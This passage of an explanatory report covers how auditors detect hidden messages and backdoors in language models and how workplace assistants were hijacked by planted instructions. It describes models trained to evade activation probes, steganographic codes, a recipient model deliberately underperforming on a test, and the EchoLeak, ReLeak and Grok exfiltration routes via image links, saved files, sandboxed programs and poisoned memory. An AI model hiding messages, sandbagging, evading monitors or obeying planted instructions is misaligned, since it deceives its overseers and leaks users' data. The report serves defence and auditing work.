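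An auditor might try to recover the hidden message instead of only detecting that a text contains one. Recovery is much stronger evidence, since ordinary fine-tuning would not encode the user's password in the wording of an email. The victim also learns which password to change.

Westphal and colleagues measured how well classifiers could recover hidden messages without the key. The classifiers succeeded every time with the simple code in *TrojanStego* but did much worse with a less predictable code. The less predictable code also worked better for the intended recipient, raising the share of secrets received in full from 17% to 30% on one Llama model and from 24% to 43% on one Ministral model. An auditor's failure to read a message is therefore weak evidence that no message exists.

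### Looking for the secret inside the model

With white-box access, the auditor can look for the secret in the model's activations rather than its text. Westphal and colleagues put known secrets into 1,000 prompts and recorded the models' activations during their replies. They then trained linear probes, which make predictions from a weighted sum of activations, to work out the secret. Any model that has read a password holds some trace of it, so the auditor has to check whether the trace is clearer in the suspect model than in the original.

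The probes usually read the secret more accurately in the compromised models than in the base models, by up to 33%. The difference was largest in the last layer, just before the model chooses a token. There the probes correctly read 95 to 100% of the bits in most of the compromised models and about 60% in the base models.

An auditor has to know the code to read individual bits, and real auditors seldom do. A second type of probe needs only the planted secrets and predicts a numerical representation of each one. Its advantage was smaller, but it worked with every code. It usually worked even in a control experiment in which the researchers scrambled the messages so that no recipient could decode them, so a model's activations can reveal a secret that can't be recovered from its text.

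The auditor still needs the original model and a good guess about what kind of secret to plant. The comparison also covers only compromised and unmodified models, so it doesn't show how often the probes would falsely flag a model fine-tuned for legitimate purposes, which might also keep details from the prompt more readily available.

A June 2026 follow-up by Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, *Now You (Still) See Me*, tested whether an attacker could defeat the probes. They built compromised versions of five open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion weights. Each secret could be any four keyboard characters, about 81 million possibilities. They used a linear probe and a small neural network, and flagged a model only if the secret was easier to read than in the base model at every layer they checked. They set the threshold at each layer to give 5% false alarms on the base model.

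Each of the five models was caught by at least one probe. After the researchers trained the models further to suppress the signal, neither probe flagged any of them. The recipient still received the complete secret in 58 to 79% of replies, and the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks were 1 to 8 points below those of the original models. The training had targeted only the linear probe, so the failure of the neural network probe suggests that the models had not merely learned to fool one detector.

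The strict rule made evasion easier, because a model had to look normal at only one layer to pass. Flagging a model for any single suspicious layer would catch more compromised models but also cause more false alarms. If each of four layers had a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, this looser rule would wrongly flag about 19% of clean models, while the strict rule would flag almost none.

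### How fixed prompts brought the signal back

The recipient could still read the secret in the text, so the activations that produced the text must have contained it. The follow-up explains how the probes could miss it. Prompts vary in ways that don't affect their meaning, such as "Could you compare these quotes?" and "Please compare these quotes". A model can mix the secret with this variation so that neither is readable alone.

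In a simple case, the model combines a secret bit with a bit set by the prompt's wording, storing 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. If the wording varies at random, the stored bit is 1 half the time whatever the secret is, so a probe that looks only at that bit can't recover the secret. If the auditor always uses the same wording, the stored bit either always equals the secret or is always its opposite, so the probe can learn to read the secret from it.

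Westphal and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the recipient may be left with up to δ bits of uncertainty about the secret. If the incidental variation has less entropy than the secret's entropy minus δ, part of the secret must appear in the activations that carry the content. A random choice among 81 million secrets has about 26 bits of entropy, so if δ is 1, an auditor needs to reduce the incidental variation to below about 25 bits.

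To try this, they wrote prompts from a fixed template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", varying only the task and the planted secret. Each test used 2,000 prompts. At first, 250 came from the template and the rest from a varied collection, then they replaced more of the varied prompts with template ones. As the share of template prompts rose, the secret became easier to read, and both types of probe could again tell all five evasive models from their originals. The hidden channel still worked, with 52 to 77% of secrets arriving complete.

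The comparison with the base model matters here too. When the researchers changed only the secret in otherwise identical prompts, even the clean models revealed a lot about the secret. An auditor who looked only at the suspect model's score could mistake this for a leak.

The evasive models had trained against varied prompts but not against the template, so the result also may not hold against a later attacker who prepares for both. The theorem implies that this would be harder, but it relies on a simplified split of the activations into content and incidental variation, and the researchers acknowledge that they studied only one narrow scenario.

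### Whom the text helps

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, look for the effect of a hidden message, whereas all the methods above look for its traces. A hidden message is useful to someone who can decode it, so the text should help the suspected recipient more than it helps an equally capable reader without the key, whom they call the Sentinel. The test needs no sample of normal text, and because it doesn't depend on the text's statistics, it can in principle expose even a perfectly secure code.

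The auditor chooses a task with a known answer and scores both readers with and without the text. The steganographic gap is

gap = (recipient with text − recipient without) − (Sentinel with text − Sentinel without).

Dividing it by the recipient's own improvement gives the normalised gap, the share of the useful information that only the recipient can use.

Suppose Firm A uses a pricing program to read the homeowner's email, and the auditor has a copy of that program. The program and the Sentinel each guess which of four equally common ranges the homeowner's budget falls into. Without the email, both are right 25% of the time. With it, the program is right 85% of the time, and the Sentinel is right 40% of the time because the email openly contains a few clues. The program gains 60 percentage points and the Sentinel 15, so the gap is 45 points. Dividing that by the program's gain gives a normalised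 gap of 45/60 = 0.75.

If the auditor measured each of the four rates on 100 separate cases, the gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so a gap of 45 would be convincing but a gap of 10 would not. If the email stated the budget openly, the homeowner's data would still have leaked, but both readers would score 100% and the gap would be zero.

The test works only if the auditor has the recipient, or a faithful copy, and can safely show it the text. The recipient must also try its best, because one that recognises the test can underperform on purpose, and it must use the information during the test, not months later. An installer reading emails in its own office meets none of these conditions. The test is better suited to a model's written reasoning, because the suspected sender and recipient are then the same model, which the auditor can run repeatedly.

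Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models in which they had planted codes. In one experiment, models kept track of coin tosses using code words such as "Sun" for heads. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel had none of the code words and 0.29 when it had half of them. A gap can also appear just because the Sentinel is less capable, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several Sentinels.

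The choice of task matters as much. In another experiment, researchers scrambled the letters in a piece of reasoning but left the numbers alone. The gap was near zero for solving the arithmetic problem but large for telling whether the reasoning mentioned being in a test. An auditor who checks only whether the email reveals the homeowner's budget could miss a hidden phone number.

The test also doesn't count a slant as steganography if anyone can notice it. A model that summarised loan applications learned to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh applicants positively. An ordinary model could predict the loan decision from the summaries just as well, with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. Similarly, an assistant that describes Firm A warmly and Firm B coolly shows bias, but not steganography.

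### Rewriting the text

An operator can disrupt a hidden channel without knowing whether it exists. Having a second model paraphrase every reply before it goes out removes most of the original word choices, and the message with them. In the simple code that Meier and colleagues used, each changed token has a 50% chance of flipping a bit, and an added or missing word shifts everything after it. A few small edits aren't enough, because a compromised model can repeat its secret and the recipient needs only one undamaged copy.

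In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) measured how well rewriting works against hidden messages and how much harmless text it alters. They started with 104 clean replies and used two methods to make versions with hidden messages. One hid about one bit in each token, and the other swapped synonyms to hide one to four bits in a whole reply. They compared rewriting everything with rewriting only what a detector flagged, running the detector at a sensitive setting and at one with a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

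| | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token messages disrupted | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonym messages disrupted | 103 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| Clean replies rewritten | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriting worked almost perfectly, but the cautious detector almost never triggered it for messages hidden in synonyms. These messages are hard to notice because they are only one to four bits long and change very little of the text. That is too short for an address, but an assistant needs only one bit to tell Firm A whether the homeowner has more than £3,000 to spend.

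"Disrupted" here means that the complete message didn't arrive, so part of it could in theory have survived. After the rewriting, the decoder for the token messages still produced output, but only 49.6% of its bits were correct, no better than random guessing.

In a smaller trial with 48 replies and the sensitive detector, an attacker could see whether each message had arrived and switch to the other method if it hadn't. By the fourth round, 12 of the 48 messages got through, compared with 6 for an attacker who never changed anything. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every message that got through used synonyms.

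Rewriting every reply removes the need for a detector, but it takes time, and the rewriting model could change a price or drop a condition from a guarantee in a harmless reply. Dimgba and Williams used only other models, not human readers, to assess the quality of the rewritten text, so how much rewriting harms the replies users see is still uncertain. The operator also has to trust the rewriting model, since a compromised one could add a message of its own.

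Further training can also break a channel by accident. When Meier and colleagues trained their compromised models on about 1,500 harmless examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65% and no complete password got through. After 7,000 examples, the share was 50%, the same as guessing. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own work might therefore remove a simple channel without learning it was there.

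Neither defence identifies the attacker, and rewriting destroys evidence unless the operator keeps the original replies. Because rewriting is designed to preserve meaning, it would not remove a preference for Firm A or a hidden message that depends on which facts the assistant mentions. The homeowner can get much the same protection by writing to Firm A in their own words and using the assistant's email only as a guide to what to ask.

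## Comparing a served model with a trusted copy

An auditor can't detect a perfect code in an email from the text alone. But if they also have a reference model (a trusted copy of the model that supposedly wrote the email), they can check whether the copy would have written the same words. This works best if the auditor can reproduce the random choices behind the text, because they can then check individual words. Otherwise, they have to compare many replies statistically.

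### Repeating the random choices

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a check against one way of stealing a model's weights. An intruder who controls the servers that run a company's model hides the weights, a little at a time, in ordinary replies that an accomplice outside the company can decode. The same check applies to a server that hides a homeowner's budget in an email.

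A server chooses a model's words using random numbers from a program that always produces the same series from the same starting number, called a seed. Suppose "higher" and "steeper" each have a 50% probability of being the next word, and the server writes "higher" if the next random number is below 0.5. If the seed gives 0.30, an uncompromised server writes "higher". A server that must write "steeper" to encode its next hidden bit has to depart from the seed, even though "steeper" looks normal in the email. The check can therefore expose a code that leaves the text's statistics unchanged.

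It works in five steps:

1. A gateway outside the intruder's control records every prompt, reply and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the prompt and the recorded reply through the trusted copy in a single pass, which gives the copy's probabilities at every position.
4. It uses the seed to work out which token the copy would have chosen at each position, and scores the token that the server actually sent.
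5. Security staff investigate if too many tokens score badly.

The verifier reads the recorded reply instead of generating its own, because one different word near the start of a new reply would change everything after it. Reading is also about three to five times as fast, because the hardware doesn't have to produce one token at a time.

### Why honest servers disagree

Even with the same seed, two honest servers sometimes choose different words. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of graphics processor and on how many other requests it is handling. If the seed gives 0.4999 and rounding moves the boundary between the two words from 0.5 to 0.4998, an honest server will write "steeper" where the verifier expects "higher".

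When a model receives the same prompt and seed repeatedly, its replies usually continue the same way from any given point. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the replies as a tree that branches wherever they diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own hardware, the figure was 99.8%.

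The score has to allow for these differences. One version centres a narrow bell curve on the random number and measures how much of the curve falls within the range assigned to the token. With a width of 0.01 and a random number of 0.30, "steeper" scores almost zero. With a random number of 0.499, it scores 0.46, which is too high for the verifier to flag. The software used in the experiments chooses tokens differently. It uses the seed to give every token a random bonus, then picks the token with the highest total. The verifier recalculates the bonuses and estimates the chance that rounding errors could have given the recorded token the highest total.

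### How much can still get through

The intruder can still hide data at the points where honest servers might disagree. If the verifier would accept any token in the set *A*ₜ at position *t*, a reply can carry at most

Σ log₂ |*A*ₜ| bits,

where |*A*ₜ| is the number of tokens in the set. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries one bit. Rinberg and colleagues suggest, as a simplification, that about 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. A 300-token email could then carry about 6 bits, compared with 300 for a code that hides one bit in every token. A determined intruder might find prompts that produce more of these points.

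The researchers measured the limit on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the score alone gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible rating, so they also checked whether a badly scoring token was among the model's eight most likely choices. They counted it as suspicious if it was, since it could then carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and as dangerous otherwise.

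With both checks, less than 0.5% of the original capacity remained. If the model takes up one terabyte and the servers send out a terabyte of replies a day, stealing it would take more than 200 days instead of one. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because it is below 10⁻² in the paper's abstract but 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower, in its list of contributions. At the higher rate, about three tokens in an honest 300-token reply would be flagged, while at the lower rate only about three such replies in a hundred would contain a flagged token. At either rate, one flagged token is weak evidence of theft, so the operator has to look for users or machines with unusually many.

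Such a limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. A freely chosen token can carry about 16 bits, so 0.5% of the capacity is about 0.08 bits per token, or 24 bits in a 300-token email. That is more than enough to encode the homeowner's budget, and two emails could carry a phone number. These figures are upper limits, and a real code would probably carry less.

The operator doesn't need to check every reply. If 1 in 100 contains hidden data, a random sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100 such replies. Protecting the verification system is probably harder. The intruder must not be able to alter the records or the verification server, predict which replies it will check, or choose the seeds. An intruder who controlled the seeds could generate many versions of an email and send one that happened to contain the right bits, and every token in it would pass. The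 method also doesn't detect data sent through the timing of replies.

### Testing whether an API serves the advertised model

Most customers can't see the seeds. If the model's weights are public, they can avoid the problem by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR*, a companion paper, that a dishonest provider could behave well only at that setting. To test ordinary service, a customer has to compare many replies from the provider with many from a trusted copy.

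Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to the trusted copy, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* and *x*′ are replies from the trusted copy, *y* and *y*′ are replies from the provider, E is an average, and *k* counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If both sources run the same model in the same way, their replies match each other as often as they match among themselves, and the MMD is zero. Samples always differ a little by chance, so the auditor also compares the trusted copy with itself many times to see how large a difference chance can produce.

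In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It almost always detected a completely different model, but it told two members of the Llama family apart only about three quarters of the time. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

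In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints, from nine providers offering four Llama models, with the official weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. On the Wikipedia passages, the output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from that of the official weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

When a model's weights are secret, the developer's own API can serve as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* used it to test unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions.

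### Why harmless changes fail the test

The MMD measures the size of a change, and harmless changes can be as large as harmful ones. Suppose the trusted copy of the boiler assistant opens half its replies with "Based" and half with "After", and recommends each firm half the time. One provider compresses the weights to save money, and its assistant now opens 60% of its replies with "Based" but still recommends each firm half the time. Another provider tampers with the assistant so that it recommends Firm A 60% of the time, and the openings stay the same.

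At the word that changed, two replies from the trusted copy match with probability 0.5. Two replies from the altered assistant match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one reply from each matches with probability 0.5. If nothing else differs, both providers get the same result:

MMD = 0.5 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.02.

The auditor has to read the replies, or swap the names on the quotes, to find out which assistant favours Firm A.

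Real providers differ in similarly harmless ways. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public versions of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's was close to the reference, and Silicon Flow's behaved like the compressed model the company advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, from Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A test can also flag an unintended fault. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and had gone unnoticed for weeks.

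A dishonest provider can exploit this variation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise benchmark questions and use the advertised model only for those, or randomly mix its replies with those of a cheaper model. More sensitive tests require knowing precisely how an honest provider would run the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of the provider's replies among about 100 replies from a local copy of the advertised model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. But an honest provider using a different temperature setting can also make the ranks uneven.

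The newest of these tests looks for a pattern that honest settings don't usually produce. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, note that a changed setting makes all the replies slightly more or less surprising to the trusted copy, whereas occasional substitution adds a few very surprising ones. For each reply, they calculate

*z* = Σ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ *σ*ₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is how surprising the token at position *t* is to the trusted copy, *H*ₜ is how surprising the copy expects a token there to be, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance of that surprise. They choose the temperature that brings the average *z* closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. Then they count the replies with *z* above 3. The provider fails if the count is higher than one would expect under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

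The simulated providers answered 10% of requests with a different model, and the auditor had 200 requests. The table shows how often the audit caught these providers.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short replies | Longer replies, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
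| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Smaller model from the same family | 89% | 100% |

After Mei and colleagues adjusted the rank test and Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same honest settings, neither test ever caught the main substitutes on the short replies. The new audit wrongly flagged the worst affected of 26 ordinary endpoints in 6.9% of trials, and most of the others in under 1%. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The new audit still couldn't tell every harmless change from substitution, since it flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones.

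A test for surprising replies would probably miss the boiler assistant's preference. When two quotes are close, the trusted copy recommends Firm A half the time, so recommending it is not surprising. The tampering changes how often the assistant recommends Firm A, which an auditor can see only by counting recommendations.

### A backdoor that querying cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a served model can differ from its trusted copy in ways an auditor can't find even with many well-chosen questions. The theorem concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few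 digits.

The proof uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, though anyone with the matching public key can check it. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. Even a tester who can query both models would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which they differ, and cryptographers believe no efficient method can do this.

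Brute force doesn't help either. If a random input has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a tester who tries a billion inputs a second for a century has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding one.

The theorem doesn't cover a tester who can read the model and might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues separately proved that, for two simple types of model whose training relies on random features, even someone with the weights and the training data can't efficiently detect the backdoor. They left other popular training methods as an open question.

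Querying alone can't show that a language model service is free of backdoors, because a dishonest provider could put a signature check in the software around any model. But the theorem doesn't show that someone could train such a check into the model's weights, and it applies only to behaviour that depends on a secret key. An assistant that favours Firm A whenever anyone asks about boilers does so without a signature, so the theorem doesn't imply that its bias is hard to detect.

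Firm A writes its own quotes, however, and could print a signed reference number on each one to trigger the preference. An auditor couldn't sign a new quote, so no number of invented quotes would reveal the preference. The auditor could see it by testing the assistant with a genuine quote from a customer.

### Recovering or removing the backdoor

Most of the backdoors researchers have planted in language models come from poisoned training data, and these are easier for a defender to uncover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule the model learns only from the labels on its training examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the attacker's training procedure. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also be too hard for the model.

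Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this argument. The backdoor and the defender's reconstruction both improved with more examples when the secret rule was easy, but stayed at chance level when it was cryptographically hard. The result doesn't cover an attacker who writes the rule directly into the weights or controls the randomness of training. It also depends on the defender already having examples of the trigger, which an auditor investigating an unknown backdoor usually lacks.

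Another approach is to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to do this:

- The trainer could prove that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers that it didn't choose. This is expensive, and doesn't work well if the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise to design the procedure.
- The customer could train the model a little further, but the researchers show that signature-based backdoors can survive this.
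- The customer could add random noise to each input to spoil the trigger. This requires knowing how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design around it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, extends this idea by showing that a backdoor's effects can be removed without detecting the backdoor when the correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical functions. For a linear function *f*, for instance, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*), so a customer can pick a random *r*, ask the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtract the answers. The model never sees *x*, which may contain the trigger. An assistant's replies, such as advice about boilers, follow no such formula, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

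### When the trusted copy is compromised

All these comparisons assume that the reference model is clean. If the served model and the trusted copy both recommend Firm A 60% of the time, the MMD is 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.52 = 0. Checking the seed doesn't help either. If a company downloads one of Meier and colleagues' doctored models and uses the same weights as its reference, the copy hides the password in the same words, so the reply passes. Rinberg and colleagues state that their method offers no defence when leaking data is the model's intended behaviour.

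An older copy might predate the tampering. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using a version of the code from before the intruder got in, and Gao and colleagues propose comparing an API with its own earlier replies. But an auditor who uses an older model also has to distinguish tampering from every legitimate update since then. For a model with secret weights, the only reference available to outsiders is usually the developer's own service. If a reseller's outputs match that service, this is some evidence that the reseller is serving the developer's model, but it doesn't show whether the developer's model was compromised.

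## Workplace assistants hijacked by what they read

If an assistant's weights are clean, comparing it with a trusted copy won't reveal an attack that comes from something it reads. Given the same email, the copy would follow the same planted instructions and produce the same output. Since 2025, researchers have used these prompt injections to make Microsoft's and xAI's assistants leak private data. The leaked data is in a web address, a file or a piece of code, so it can be found without a key or a reference model, but it is often in a part of the output that the user never reads.

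### How reading an email leads to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches their mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to its context, the text that the model reads before answering. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email the company's employees, and Copilot may retrieve those emails along with confidential files.

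The user's request and the material the assistant reads reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show which parts came from the user, and developers train models to treat the rest as information, not orders. This training makes a model less likely to obey planted instructions but can't guarantee that it will ignore them, whereas ordinary software can keep commands and data in separate channels. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, repeats experts' warning that the problem may never be fully fixed.

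The attacker also needs a way to get the data out, and can use a web address to do it. An address can carry extra text after the name of the site, and the server that receives the request can record all of it. Suppose Firm A's emailed quote contains planted instructions. The homeowner asks an assistant to compare the quotes, and it does so accurately, then adds a tiny image whose address points to Firm A's server and ends in "budget=4000". To display the image, the homeowner's browser has to request it, and the request sends Firm A the budget even if the server has no image to send back.

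A web address can carry far more data than can be hidden in an email's wording. If each character is one of 64 symbols, a 1,000-character address carries 6,000 bits, at 6 bits per character. A 300-token email that hides one bit per token carries 300 bits.

### EchoLeak

The best-known case is EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, discovered it, and Ravia (2025) explains how it worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the attacker's email or follow a link, but they did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. This was in effect an activation condition, so an auditor who asked about other subjects would have seen no sign of the attack.

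Microsoft had four safeguards, and all of them failed. A classifier was supposed to screen incoming text for planted instructions, Copilot to remove links to outside sites from its answers, the browser to load images only from approved addresses, and Copilot to cite its sources. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) notes that when only the first two had failed, the attacker still needed the employee to click a link. The attack became zero-click once the browser loaded an image automatically.

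The employee would have seen an answer to their own question, with an image in it and no mention of the email. An attacker has no reason to spoil the answer, so a good answer doesn't show that nothing leaked. The raw text of the reply was much more informative, because the image's address contained the stolen data. The browser's request for the image also contained the data, but the request went to a Microsoft site, which then contacted the attacker's server. A company that watched only for connections to unfamiliar sites would have missed the leak, because it would have seen the employee's browser contacting Microsoft.

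Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Ravia says that, to his team's knowledge, company administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

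No real victims are known, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. Microsoft runs the service and could have searched its records for such requests, so its statement is somewhat credible, though Ravia doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. A customer would have found it hard to check independently. Researchers who attack their own test accounts know that a leak has worked because they control the server that receives the data, but a victim's employer can't see the attacker's server.

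### Copilot's leaks in 2026

Findings from two more security firms show how little a user may see. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on the business version of Copilot. It could steal emails, meeting details and one-time login codes, among other data, according to Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026). The victim had to click a link, but The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that it led to a genuine Microsoft address. ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data* says that after the click, the victim saw only that Copilot was "thinking".

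Opinions differed on how much the need for a click protected users. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the user had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, judging that it needed no action from the user. The higher ratings seem more realistic, since a careful employee who checked the link would have found Microsoft's name in it.

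Varonis's *CoSnitch* (2026) followed in August and covered Copilot Personal, the consumer version. One click on a link was again enough to make Copilot carry out the attacker's commands without showing the user. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* quotes Varonis's summary of "three vulnerabilities, one click, and zero anomalous signals". The data still had to leave, so "zero anomalous signals" can only mean that nothing about the traffic stood out.

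At first the attacker could reach only what the victim had told Copilot, plus Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the victim had connected them. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* adds that a web page could place instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked Copilot to summarize it. The instructions remained even after the user changed their password. An auditor who checks only what the assistant is reading today would miss them, so the audit has to cover its memory as well.

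Checking the first prompt isn't enough either. Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* describes an earlier attack on Copilot Personal in which later commands came from the attacker's server, so nobody could tell from the first prompt which data was being stolen.

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it about eight months later. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused it.

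The most recent case best shows where to look for evidence. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, the renamed team that found EchoLeak. All three attacks began like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, but the data left in different ways.

The first attack also put the data in an image's address. The browser loaded the image through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which passed the data to an outside server. SearchLeak had used a similar route, so Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak evidently left some versions of that route open.

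In the second attack, Copilot saved a document that contained a link with the data in it. Microsoft's servers, which process new files in the background, then requested the link. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. Someone watching the reply and the employee's network connection would have missed the request because it came from Microsoft's servers.

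The third attack needed no link. Copilot can write and run small programs in an isolated environment called a sandbox, and one of these programs sent the data directly to an outside server. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* points out that Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The evidence was in the program and in the sandbox's network traffic, but a customer is unlikely to see that traffic.

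Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. In his opening lines, Faisal writes that Microsoft said no customers were affected. In the rest of his article and in Antipov's account, the statement comes from Cato, which says only that it knows of no victims. Cato can't see most customers' traffic, so its statement is much weaker evidence than a search of Microsoft's own records would be.

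Cato's researchers used AI agents to generate test cases and study Copilot's refusals. Varonis likewise found CoSnitch by talking to Copilot. Black-box access was therefore enough to discover that these assistants could leak data, but detecting an actual leak is a different task.

### Grok's chat histories

The weakness also exists outside Microsoft. In August 2026, Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* showed that asking xAI's Grok to summarise a web page could give away the user's chat data. If the page contained planted instructions, Grok opened a site the attacker controlled and included the data in the web address. Arntz lists the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history among the data taken.

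The user saw no warning and didn't have to click anything. Opening another page is normal for an assistant researching a summary, and Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* describes the leak as part of a seemingly normal web request. An observer would have little reason to worry about the second page without reading its full address, which contained the conversation.

Adversa reported the flaw to xAI in June, and Arntz wrote on 25 August that xAI had not acted on it.

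| Leak | What the victim did | What the victim saw | Where the evidence was | Found by | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked a question | An answer with an image | Image address; request to a Microsoft site | Aim Labs | None, according to Microsoft |
| CoSnitch | Clicked a link | No sign of the leak | Outgoing traffic that looked ordinary | Varonis | None found by Varonis |
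| ReLeak, image | Asked a question | An answer with an image | Image address; request to Bing | Cato AI Labs | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, document | Asked a question | An answer and a saved file | Link in the file; request from Microsoft's servers | Cato AI Labs | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, program | Asked a question | An answer | The program; traffic from the sandbox | Cato AI Labs | None known to Cato |
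| Grok | Asked for a summary | No warning | Address that Grok opened | Adversa AI | None reported |

A leak can be easier to detect than hidden wording, where the evidence is spread thinly over ordinary words. An auditor needs many answers to show that an assistant favours Firm A, but a single image address is enough to show a leak if it contains the homeowner's budget and points to Firm A's server. The auditor needs the raw reply and any files, programs and requests the assistant produced. An employee sees almost none of this, and their employer may have to rely on Microsoft and on Copilot's audit records.

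### Restricting where data can go

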